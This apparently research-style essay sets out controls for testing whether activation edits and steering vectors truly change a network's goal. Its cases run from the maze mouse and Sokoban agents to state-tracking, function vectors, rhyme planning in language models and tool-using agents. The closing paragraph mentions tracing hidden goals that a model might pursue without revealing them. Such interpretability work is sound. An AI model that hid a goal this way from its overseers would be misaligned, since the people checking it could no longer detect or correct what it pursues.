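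For a memoryless network, this test takes little compute, because a single table of move probabilities gives the chance of arrival from every start. A maze 13 squares wide has only about a hundred open squares. Mini and colleagues already computed action probabilities at every open square to map how the cheese vector and the top-right vector change the policy. The arrows on these maps show the probability of "right" minus that of "left", and the probability of "up" minus that of "down". The arrival rate should be computed from the probabilities themselves, because a mouse equally likely to go left or right has the same arrow as a mouse that stands still.

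New starting points can also be unfamiliar to the policy. The mouse always starts at the bottom left of the maze, so training probably included few images of it deep in the bottom-right region. If the edited mouse does poorly from there, the experimenter should check how well the unedited mouse does from the same square, with real cheese at B, before attributing the poor performance to the edit.

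### Targets that require moving away first

In the example, B is directly to the right of S, but the first two moves take the mouse slightly farther from it. A stronger version puts the mouse at the closed end of a corridor. If B is two squares to the right, behind one wall square, and the corridor runs five squares to the left before it turns, the mouse must go five squares left, two up, seven right and two down, which is sixteen steps. The straight-line distance to B grows from two squares to about seven before it starts to shrink.

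Those first five moves could not come from an edit that attracts the mouse to whatever is close, but they could come from one that triggers "go left". The layout therefore needs a mirror image in which the corridor runs to the right.

The score for this test will probably be low even for real cheese, since the unedited network is also less likely to reach cheese when the path is longer. A low arrival rate under the edit is therefore evidence against the edit only if the unedited network does clearly better. Reporting the share of runs that complete the first five moves also helps, because it separates runs where the mouse never left from runs where it got lost later.

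This test needs no loops, so experimenters can apply it to existing results. They can take the scores for many target squares and separate out the targets that the path first leads away from. If the edit works only on the other targets, the average over all targets has hidden a serious weakness.

### Removing the edit midway

Where the mouse is when the edit stops matters more than when the edit stops. If the mouse is in a corridor that leads to both A and B, its next moves are the same whichever it pursues. In the example, the top-left corner of the loop is a good place to stop the edit, because A is one step up and B is to the right.

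For a memoryless network, the test only checks that the experimenter's code removed the edit. A network with memory may keep going toward B after the edit is removed, and then the experimenter has to find out what the memory holds. It could hold the new target or a route to B that the network planned while the edit was active.

To tell whether the network stored only a route or the target itself, the experimenter can combine two tests by removing the edit and blocking the mouse's route at the same moment. The mouse should return to its old goal or get stuck if the network stored only a route, but find the other way to B if it stored the target. As a comparison, the experimenter can also replace the network's memory when removing the edit, using the memory from an unedited run that reached the same square. If the mouse then heads for A, the stored information had kept it going toward B.

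### Targets that training never rewarded

A network may have learned a separate habit for each place where it found reward in training. An edit could then steer the network to any of those places by selecting the matching habit, but fail everywhere else. Testing for this requires targets that never held the reward in training.

The maze network trained with cheese only in one corner, so any target outside that corner works for this test. For a network that trained with cheese everywhere, the experimenter has to train a new copy that never finds cheese in some region, then aim the edit at that region. The copy must still go to real cheese there, because the test compares the effect of the edit with that behavior.

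When the new goal is a kind of object, the rat experiments with food, water and wood suggest a further check. If an edit makes an agent collect purple keys, the experimenter can remove all the purple keys and leave other keys and objects. The agent should act like a copy trained to collect purple keys and placed in the same room. If it instead collects some other object just as reliably, the edit may have strengthened picking things up in general, and its earlier preference for purple may have come from something else.

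### Scoring the tests

A raw success rate means little when the layout itself makes the task harder. A version of the share of possible improvement, with the random control as its baseline, corrects for this:

$$F = \frac{E-R}{G-R},$$

where $E$ is the success rate with the edit, $R$ is the rate with the random control, and $G$ is the rate in the reference condition. All three come from the same layouts. A score of 0 means the edit did no better than a random one, and a score of 1 means it did as well as real cheese at the target. Negative scores and scores above 1 are possible.

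In an invented example with 200 mazes per condition, an experimenter tests an edit with the usual route open, then blocks that route and leaves a second one open.

| Layout | Edit, $E$ | Random control, $R$ | Reference, $G$ | Score, $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route open | 82% | 20% | 95% | 0.83 |
| Route blocked | 31% | 18% | 90% | 0.18 |

The score is (82 − 20)/(95 − 20), or 0.83, with the route open and (31 − 18)/(90 − 18), or 0.18, with the route blocked. Blocking the route lowers the unedited network's success rate with real cheese only from 95% to 90%, but it lowers the edited network's rate from 82% to 31%. The edit therefore fails the test, and its effect in the open mazes depended on the route.

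Chance can't explain a drop of that size. The 95% margin on a success rate $p$ from $n$ independent mazes is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 6 points for 31% in 200 mazes. The score has its own margin, because all three rates are uncertain. It comes to about ±0.11 for the blocked layout and ±0.08 for the open one. The two ranges, 0.07 to 0.29 and 0.75 to 0.91, are far apart.

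In the blocked mazes, the edit still outperforms the random control by 13 points, with a margin of error of about 8, so it probably has some effect there. The experimenter should look at the 62 mazes in which the mouse arrived. If the second route in most of them happened to start with the same moves as the blocked one, that would be a simple explanation for the remaining effect.

The margins assume 200 different mazes. With 25 mazes run eight times each, runs in the same maze tend to succeed or fail together, and in the worst case the margin on 31% grows to about 18 points. The experimenter can instead estimate the margin by resampling the mazes with replacement several thousand times, recomputing the score each time, and measuring how much it varies. If all three conditions use the same mazes, this method also takes advantage of the pairing.

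Like the earlier version, this score is unstable when $G$ and $R$ are close. For example, if $E$ is 25%, $R$ is 20% and $G$ is 30%, the score is 0.5. That looks like a partial success, but with 200 mazes in each condition the margin of error is about ±0.7.

Averaging the score over the tests is also a mistake. An edit that scores 0.83, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.18 averages about 0.67, but the 0.18 is the evidence that its success is false. The experimenter should set a passing score, such as 0.7, before running anything and require it in every test.

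### When a failure says nothing

If the unedited agent can't make detours, it will fail the obstacle test even with real cheese. An edit that perfectly replaced its goal would fail too, because a new goal doesn't add a skill. A low success rate for the unedited agent with real cheese is a sign of this problem. Without that reference condition, the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the edit had only pushed the agent toward certain moves.

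Two of the fifteen networks trained in the cheese task had trained with the cheese in the top-right square or the top-right 2 × 2 squares. According to Mini and colleagues, these two didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 region. For targets elsewhere, their reference rate would be about what habit alone produces, so these tests couldn't show whether an edit to their representation of the cheese had succeeded or failed.

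Their main network is an intermediate case because it sometimes goes to real cheese and sometimes ignores it, so the reference rate will probably be high in some layouts and low in others. The experimenter should select layouts where the unedited network does well, using runs that don't count toward the final score. Selecting them by how well the edit does would guarantee a good result.

If no layout has a high reference rate, the experimenter can train a copy of the network on mazes with loops and blocks. The findings would then apply only to the copy, because the extra training may have created the separation between target and route that the experiment was meant to detect.

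### What passing supports

An edit passes all of these tests if the mouse heads for B from different starts, around obstacles and by new routes, about as it would if real cheese were there. Such an edit has redirected the network, but it may have done so by making the network detect cheese at B. The experimenter still needs the test with real cheese elsewhere in the maze to tell whether the edit changed the network's information or its goal.

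Passing this test doesn't show that the network searches for a route. In a fixed maze with 100 open squares, a table of 9,900 entries could list the correct first move from every square to every other. A network that had learned such a table could reach any target from any start without comparing routes, and an edit that changed which target it looked up would redirect it completely.

A lookup table of moves for one fixed maze fails when a route is blocked. But a network trained on 100,000 mazes may have learned a rule that works on all of them. One such rule fills in dead ends. It treats every square with walls on three sides as a wall, unless it is the start or the target, and repeats this until nothing changes. In a single-path maze, the remaining squares are the path to the target. Small filters like those in the maze network could carry out each round, since a square's status depends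 only on its neighbors. In single-path mazes, the rule works for any target square and any arrangement of walls, so it would pass the obstacle test without ever considering a plan and rejecting it.

This limits how much passing the test supports Wentworth's proposal, which assumes a general-purpose search process that accepts many kinds of goals. An algorithm that fills in dead ends accepts only locations in a maze. To support the larger claim, researchers need evidence from inside the network or from how it uses extra computation, which would not help a lookup table. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* provides an example of the second kind of evidence. The researchers made the Sokoban agent stand still for five steps, which gave it fifteen extra passes through its layers. With each additional pass, the plan that their probes read from its activations generally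 matched its later moves better.

A pass also applies only to the network as it was when tested. Rats in the cross-shaped maze switched from going to a place to repeating a turn after 28 more trials, and a network could change in a similar way as training continues. Testing copies saved at different stages of training would show whether the result is stable.

### Which experiments have run these tests

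The maze study covers part of the list. Mini and colleagues aimed at every open square, so most of their targets were in places that never held cheese during training. Their retargeting scores all come from runs that start at the bottom left. Blocking a route or opening a second one would have required changing the mazes, and a release test would have been pointless because the network has no memory. Their average scores include targets that require moving away first, but they don't report these separately.

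Some of the missing tests would take little work. The team released its code and built a maze editor, so a researcher could open a loop, fill a square, and run the +5.5 edit again on the same network.

The Sokoban studies come closer to the obstacle and release tests, although they edited routes and didn't try to replace a goal. Bush and colleagues include examples of their unedited agent planning in levels where walls appear and disappear. These examples show the reference condition for an obstacle test and suggest that the agent can replace a blocked route. In the shortcut levels, the edit discouraged the agent from taking the shorter of two routes. An obstacle test there would put a real wall on the long route while the edit is active. If the agent went back to the short route and solved the level, this would add to the evidence that its goal had stayed the same.

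*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* includes a release test but does not report how often the agent abandons the imposed detour. A useful version would release the edit at squares where the detour and the better path diverge, and count how often this happens over a few hundred levels.

Poupart and colleagues' grid has two routes to one goal, so it suits an obstacle test. If a wall blocked the upper route, a vector that only makes that route more attractive should leave the steered agent's success rate close to the unedited agent's. A sharp drop would mean the vector does more damage than the small increase in average path length suggested.

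Li and colleagues judged unedited robot policies with an object swap, which tests whether a robot is pursuing a particular object, much as a new starting point tests whether an agent is pursuing a particular place. An experimenter could run the same test after editing the activations behind a named goal. If the edit changed the goal, the robot should reach for the newly chosen object wherever it is.

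In a language model, which has no corridors to block, an experimenter can instead keep an edit fixed and change the operation that follows it, as Shih and colleagues did.

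## The same controls in language models

In a language model, the equivalent of changing the route is changing the next step of the task. Scoring this requires a task in which each edit has one correct consequence. Shih and colleagues built such a task, then tested how closely a common kind of steering vector acts like an edit to the model's state.

### A state with a hidden bit

In their task, a language model is given a starting state and a list of moves, and writes down the state after each move. A state has a visible part with four possible values and a hidden bit with two. The visible part depends only on which moves have occurred, but the hidden bit also depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of the bit.

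One version uses eight units of the quaternion number system: 1, i, j, k and their negatives. The visible part is 1, i, j or k, and the hidden bit is the sign. A move multiplies the state by i, −i, j or −j. Starting from 1, the move i followed by j gives −k, while j followed by i gives k. The other version uses the eight rotations and reflections of a square, and its hidden bit distinguishes positions that differ by a half-turn.

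Shih and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write every intermediate state. For comparison, they trained a copy on the same moves and final answers without the intermediate states.

They made the edit in layer 12, at the position where the model had just written the hidden bit. Write $\mu(s)$ for the average activations in state $s$, and $\tilde s$ for the state with the same visible part and the opposite hidden bit. The edit is

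$$h' = h + \Pi_U\left(\mu(\tilde s)-\mu(s)\right),$$

where $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace. They estimated this subspace from separate data. The written text stays the same, so it may still show a minus sign after the activations have changed to match a plus sign. The size of the edit comes from the model's own activations, so there is no strength to tune.

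The next answer followed this edit in 80% of the quaternion cases and 91% of the square cases, against about 2% for random edits.

A simple classifier could read the hidden bit at the edited position with perfect accuracy in all three models, because each had just processed the token that states it. But the edit worked only in the model trained to write intermediate states, the only one that used the bit in this way. In the original model and the copy trained on final answers, agreement with the edited state stayed at chance.

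### Changing the next move

An edit could produce these results by favoring a particular answer. To test this, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state the same and changed the next move. Suppose the edit changes the state from −k to k. The result should then be −j if the next move is i, and i if the next move is j. An edit that only favored a negative sign would get the first case right and the second wrong.

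Their score was the share of answers that fit the actual move minus the share that fit the alternative, using only cases where the two moves lead to different signs. A model that ignored the move would score 0. The score was 0.57 for the quaternions and 0.68 for the square. With two possible answers, about 79% and 84% of the answers fit the actual move.

Copied activations might also carry the answer from the run they came from. In a second control, the researchers copied activations from real runs that had reached the wanted state but whose next answer conflicted with the correct answer in the test. In the quaternion cases, the model followed the current move about 80% of the time and gave the other run's answer 20% of the time, a gap of 0.595. For the square, the figures were 90% and 10%, a gap of 0.805.

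The results held up in Mistral-7B, an open model from a different developer.

| Measure | Quaternions, Qwen | Square, Qwen | Quaternions, Mistral | Square, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next answer follows the edited state | 80% | 91% | 93% | 94% |
| Gap when the next move changes | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Gap against a conflicting copied answer | 0.595 | 0.805 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

These controls can't show whether an edit changes the state the model works from or only reverses its next answer. In both versions of the task, flipping a state's hidden bit also flips the next state's, whatever the move, so either kind of edit would score equally well. A task in which the hidden bit matters only for some moves would separate the two.

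Evidence from inside the network makes a simple reversal less likely. In the quaternion task, one attention connection carries the hidden bit from the edited position to the position of the next answer, and cutting it removed 94% of the edit's effect. Cutting a matched connection from the visible part removed almost nothing. But when there was no edit, cutting the important connection left the model's answers intact, which suggests that the model can also reach the right answer by another path. In the square task, cutting any single connection removed at most 24% of the effect, and the researchers had to cut four to remove about 69%. An experimenter who edits or cuts only one place may therefore miss a state that the model uses.

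The experiments above gave the model the correct trace up to the edit. When the model wrote its own trace, the researchers kept only runs that were correct up to that point, which was 46% of the quaternion runs and 77% of the square runs. Among the runs they kept, the next answer followed the edit in 66% of the quaternion runs and 90% of the square runs. The quaternion result missed the 70% threshold the researchers had set beforehand.

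For the square, the model stayed on the edited branch about 86% of the time at each of the next three states, although the edit affected only one position. By then the model had written the changed state into its own text, and later steps could have relied on that text, so this result may not count as passing the release test.

### Function vectors

Most steering vectors come without a known rule for what should happen after they are applied. One example is Shih and colleagues' translation vector, a function vector, which is a kind that researchers build to make a model perform a task. To build it, they start with prompts that each contain ten example pairs. Some prompts have correct pairs, and others have scrambled answers, so that "dog" might appear with the Spanish word for "cat". The researchers find the attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text,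 whose outputs most help the model when inserted into scrambled prompts. They then average those outputs over many correct prompts to get the vector.

They first built such a vector for the quaternion task. It produced the wanted next state in 64% of new cases, not far below the 80% for the state edit. Comparing success rates alone would have missed how little the two edits had in common inside the network. Only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace that held the state.

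They then used two ordinary language tasks, turning present-tense verbs into the past tense with Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish with Llama-3.1-8B. Each test began with a scrambled prompt. As a reference, they replaced the activations at the last position with those from the matching correct prompt, after every remaining layer. This made both models prefer the right answer in all 64 test prompts. For every other edit, they measured how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative, and divided by the same gain under the reference:

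$$E = \frac{\text{average gain from the edit}}{\text{average gain from the reference}}.$$

An edit with no effect scores 0%, and one that does as well as the reference scores 100%.

| Edit to the scrambled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its tuned size | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Correct prompt's activations, one layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
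| Natural change for this prompt, enlarged to the vector's size | 61% | −10% |
| Average natural change, enlarged | 61% | 9% |
| Function vector for another task, same size | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, same size | 18% | −32% |

The tuned vectors were 77 times as large as the median natural change between scrambled and correct prompts in Qwen, and 26 times in Llama.

The one-layer patch inserts the exact activations that correct examples produce, but it has almost no effect. This may be because the scrambled examples are still in the prompt and later layers read them again. Information about which task to do may also be spread over several positions and layers.

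In Qwen, a vector made for another task and two other directions of the same size improved past-tense answers about as much as the past-tense vector did, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Without these comparisons, a researcher would probably have concluded that the past-tense vector represents the past tense. In Llama, only the Spanish vector had a clearly positive effect.

Two further tests resemble the release test and the swapped move. In the first, the researchers added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between wrote in response. If those layers had turned the vector into a stable internal task, the effect should have survived, but it disappeared in all 14 cases unless the subtraction came late in the network (layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama).

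For the second test, they gave each answer one of two arbitrary labels and then switched the labels. Let $g_0$ be the edit's push toward label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and $g_1$ the same push when label 1 is correct. The researchers split the effect into

$$S = \frac{g_0-g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0+g_1}{2}.$$

An edit that always adds 1 in favor of the correct label has $g_0 = 1$ and $g_1 = -1$, so $S = 1$ and $T = 0$. An edit that always adds 1 in favor of label 0 has $S = 0$ and $T = 1$. The measured $S$ was −0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama, so the vectors did not favor whichever label was correct. $T$ was −1.09 in Qwen and 0.23 in Llama, so the vectors pushed toward a fixed label. The unedited models followed the switched labels in 93% of cases for Qwen and 70% for Llama.

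Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, so the difference between Qwen and Llama may come from the tasks and settings. They also edited only the last position, and they don't know how later layers use the vectors.

The state edit did much better on every comparable test, but a state corresponds to the mouse's information about the maze, not to its goal. The model's goal, to report the state correctly, was the same before and after the edit.

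### Planned rhymes

An ending that the model writes toward is a closer analogue of a goal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for one in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used the method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, to replace part of the model with a network of 30 million more interpretable features.

The prompt was the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

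The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, and the model wrote toward "habit" instead. They could also change the last word by suppressing both candidates and injecting a "green" feature from another poem. The same edit had no effect at other positions. This is a useful control because an edit that only made "green" more likely in general should also have worked at those positions.

They then injected "green" or "rabbit" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem, the first line described moonlight and the model had originally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote about "the path of a lone white rabbit".

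The rewritten lines resemble a new-route test because the words before the ending changed too, and the edit didn't specify them. A push that affected only the final word would have kept the rest of the line, giving something like "Illuminating the peaceful green". The model had to generate its own lead-up to the new word, and it did so from different first lines, which is also a kind of new-start test.

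The 70% figure covers only how the lines ended, and the researchers did not report how many lines the model had properly rebuilt. The examples they printed are selected successes, and even these vary. One line about a robot named Claude ends with the robot trying "to be helpful and green", though nothing earlier in the line leads up to "green". One of the "rabbit" examples ends in "hare". The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method misses some of its plans.

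The edit also replaced only the planned word, setting it to "green" after the point where the model would have picked a word that rhymed. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the edited model's output no longer rhymed, though rhyming was the reason for choosing a planned word. A Sokoban edit that marks a route for a box intervenes at a similar stage.

The size of such edits is also a concern. Lindsey and colleagues suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, though such features are normally zero or positive. In another experiment, to make the model give synonyms instead of antonyms, they had to use six times the natural activation, a strength they called unnatural; the effect began at about four times. These figures are a reason to try several injection sizes with the poems too, although the figures themselves don't apply there.

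### Repeating the experiment on open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude, so several groups have looked for planned rhymes in models whose weights are public. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of first lines that rhymed with one word, such as "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhymed with another, such as "sick", and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They added this vector at one position, either the last word of the first line or the line break.

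In most models, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the original one. The researchers then tested whether the earlier words in the second line led to its rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the unsteered model supply a new last word. If the second line leads naturally to an "-ight" word, the model should often supply one even with no rhyme to match. For unsteered lines, every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, and steered lines led to their new rhymes about as well.

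This is one of the better controls in these studies because it scores the route to the target separately from whether the model reaches it. A maze experiment could do the same by stopping the mouse before it reaches the target and checking where its path was leading. One weakness is that the researchers chose the layer and position with the largest effect for each pair of rhymes, which makes the success rates look better.

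Most of these models respond to steering only on the last word of the first line, usually in early layers. Steering there may simply change which word the model detects. If a line ends in "wing" and the edit makes it look like it ends in an "-ight" word, a model that rhymes as usual will produce another "-ight" word. As with the false cheese, the edit would change the model's information but not its aim, which here is to rhyme.

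Ma and Rui (2026) found evidence for this reading in *Where's the Plan?*. They patched activations from a run with a different rhyme into Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. Patching at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all but the smallest Qwen models. Patching at the line break worked in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where it produced the new rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer. They traced this effect to five attention heads that copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break.

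Classifiers could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of every family, including those where patching it had no effect. As in the state-tracking task, information that a classifier can detect may not affect the output.

Ma and Rui also replaced activations with zeros, and with activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither produced the new rhyme, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. But they ran these controls at the last word and not at the line break. The 63% figure also comes from only five pairs of prompts, with rates for single pairs between 40% and 90%.

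Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reached a more negative conclusion. They count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model to produce a particular later word and also shapes the words in between so that they lead to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". But it would write "is" in any case, so the representation doesn't shape the word in between.

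Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen-3 models by multiplying the original rhyme's features by −3 and those of a new rhyme by 7, values they found by manual search. The larger models reached the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The words before the ending also changed, which could have meant that the model had rebuilt the line to lead to the new rhyme. To test this, they removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the steered model complete them. It reached the new rhyme equally often from both, so the steering had changed the earlier words without making them lead to the new ending any better.

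| Study | Edit | New ending reached | Does the line lead to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Injects a planned word at the line break | 70% in 25 poems | Yes in selected examples |
| Maar and colleagues, 23 open models | Adds 1.5 times an average difference | About as often as normal rhymes in most models | About as well as in unsteered lines |
| Ma and Rui, three model families | Patches one position | 63% at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, near zero there in the others | No separate test |
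| Hanna and Ameisen, Qwen-3 | Multiplies features by −3 and 7 | About 40% in the larger models | No better than the original line |

Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models, so the disagreement isn't only about which models can plan. To test the wording, Maar and colleagues turned steering off and removed the first line before asking for the last word. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering on, and strong steering might produce the rhyme after almost any line, whatever its wording. They also used larger multiples in their edits. Running Maar and colleagues' test on lines that Hanna and Ameisen's edits produced would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring.

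Hanna and Ameisen found clearer planning over shorter distances. Qwen-3 14B usually completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", in preparation for "accountant". Setting the features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by 5 made it more likely when the model had wrongly chosen "a". Multiplying random features didn't have this effect. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the model's other features, so the features for the planned word act partly through later steps.

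Yet when they steered text toward these words, models often produced the word but seldom the article that should come before it. Counting only the final word would have missed this.

### Why steering works on some prompts and fails on others

A steering vector that works on average can still fail or backfire on many prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigated why, using Contrastive Activation Addition on Llama 2-7B-Chat, a seven-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. The tests used 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality, including some sets on which earlier researchers had found steering difficult.

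Steering vectors worked more reliably when the difference between the activations for a matching and a non-matching answer pointed in a similar direction across the examples used to build the vector. They also worked more reliably when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior.

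An experimenter can measure both properties before making any edit. If the examples give inconsistent directions, a failed steering attempt is weak evidence about whether the model has the goal, because the vector probably represented the goal poorly.

Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt for the same behavior. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly well, so a vector that works reliably may be one of many that would work.

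The main lesson for retargeting experiments is to report results for each prompt. If a vector shifts the log-odds of the intended choice by 2 on 70% of prompts and by −1 on the other 30%, the average shift is 1.1, which hides the prompts that moved the wrong way. A real change of goal should persist when the wording changes, so consistency across prompts is also evidence about whether the edit changed the goal. Two-choice questions still leave much untested, because the model never has to pursue a goal over several steps.

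### Agents that act over many steps

A language-model agent calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next, so it can pursue a target for a long time. A single edited answer is weak evidence about such behavior. Arghal and colleagues, for instance, patched a grid-walking language model but scored the patches only on the next move.

Agents have an advantage over the maze network because the reference condition is often just a different instruction. For example, if an agent is instructed to buy the cheapest train ticket and a vector is intended to make it buy the earliest one, the reference is the unedited agent instructed to buy the earliest ticket.

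The experimenter can then vary the situation without changing the edit:

- Shuffle the timetable, so that the earliest train isn't always first in the list. An edit that pushes the agent toward the first item will now fail.
- Mark the earliest train as sold out. An agent that seeks an early arrival should take the next one, and the reference agent shows whether it can.
- Start from a half-finished booking for the cheapest ticket, to see whether the agent goes back and changes it.
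- Ask about something else that depends on time, such as a bus connection, to see whether the preference carries over.

The release test is harder to interpret here than in a maze, because removing the vector leaves everything the agent wrote under its influence in the transcript. If the agent has noted that it is looking for early trains, it may keep looking for them just because it reads its notes, much as the state-tracking model could read the changed state from its own trace. To check for this, the experimenter can remove the vector and also replace the transcript with one from an unedited run that reached the same page of the booking site. If the agent then returns to the cheapest ticket, it had been getting the new target from the text.

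How often the experimenter applies the edit also matters. A vector added at every position can influence each decision separately, so an agent may appear to pursue a target for fifty steps because the vector steers it at each one. Adding the vector once, for example at the word in the instruction that names the target, is a stricter test of whether the model maintains the target on its own.

Hanna and Ameisen point out that a hidden goal might be difficult to trace because it could influence many outputs without any one of them revealing it. They suggest finding a direction in the activations that corresponds to a general action, such as refusing or making a certain suggestion, and tracing backward from it. Researchers would need to apply the controls above to such a direction before treating it as a goal.
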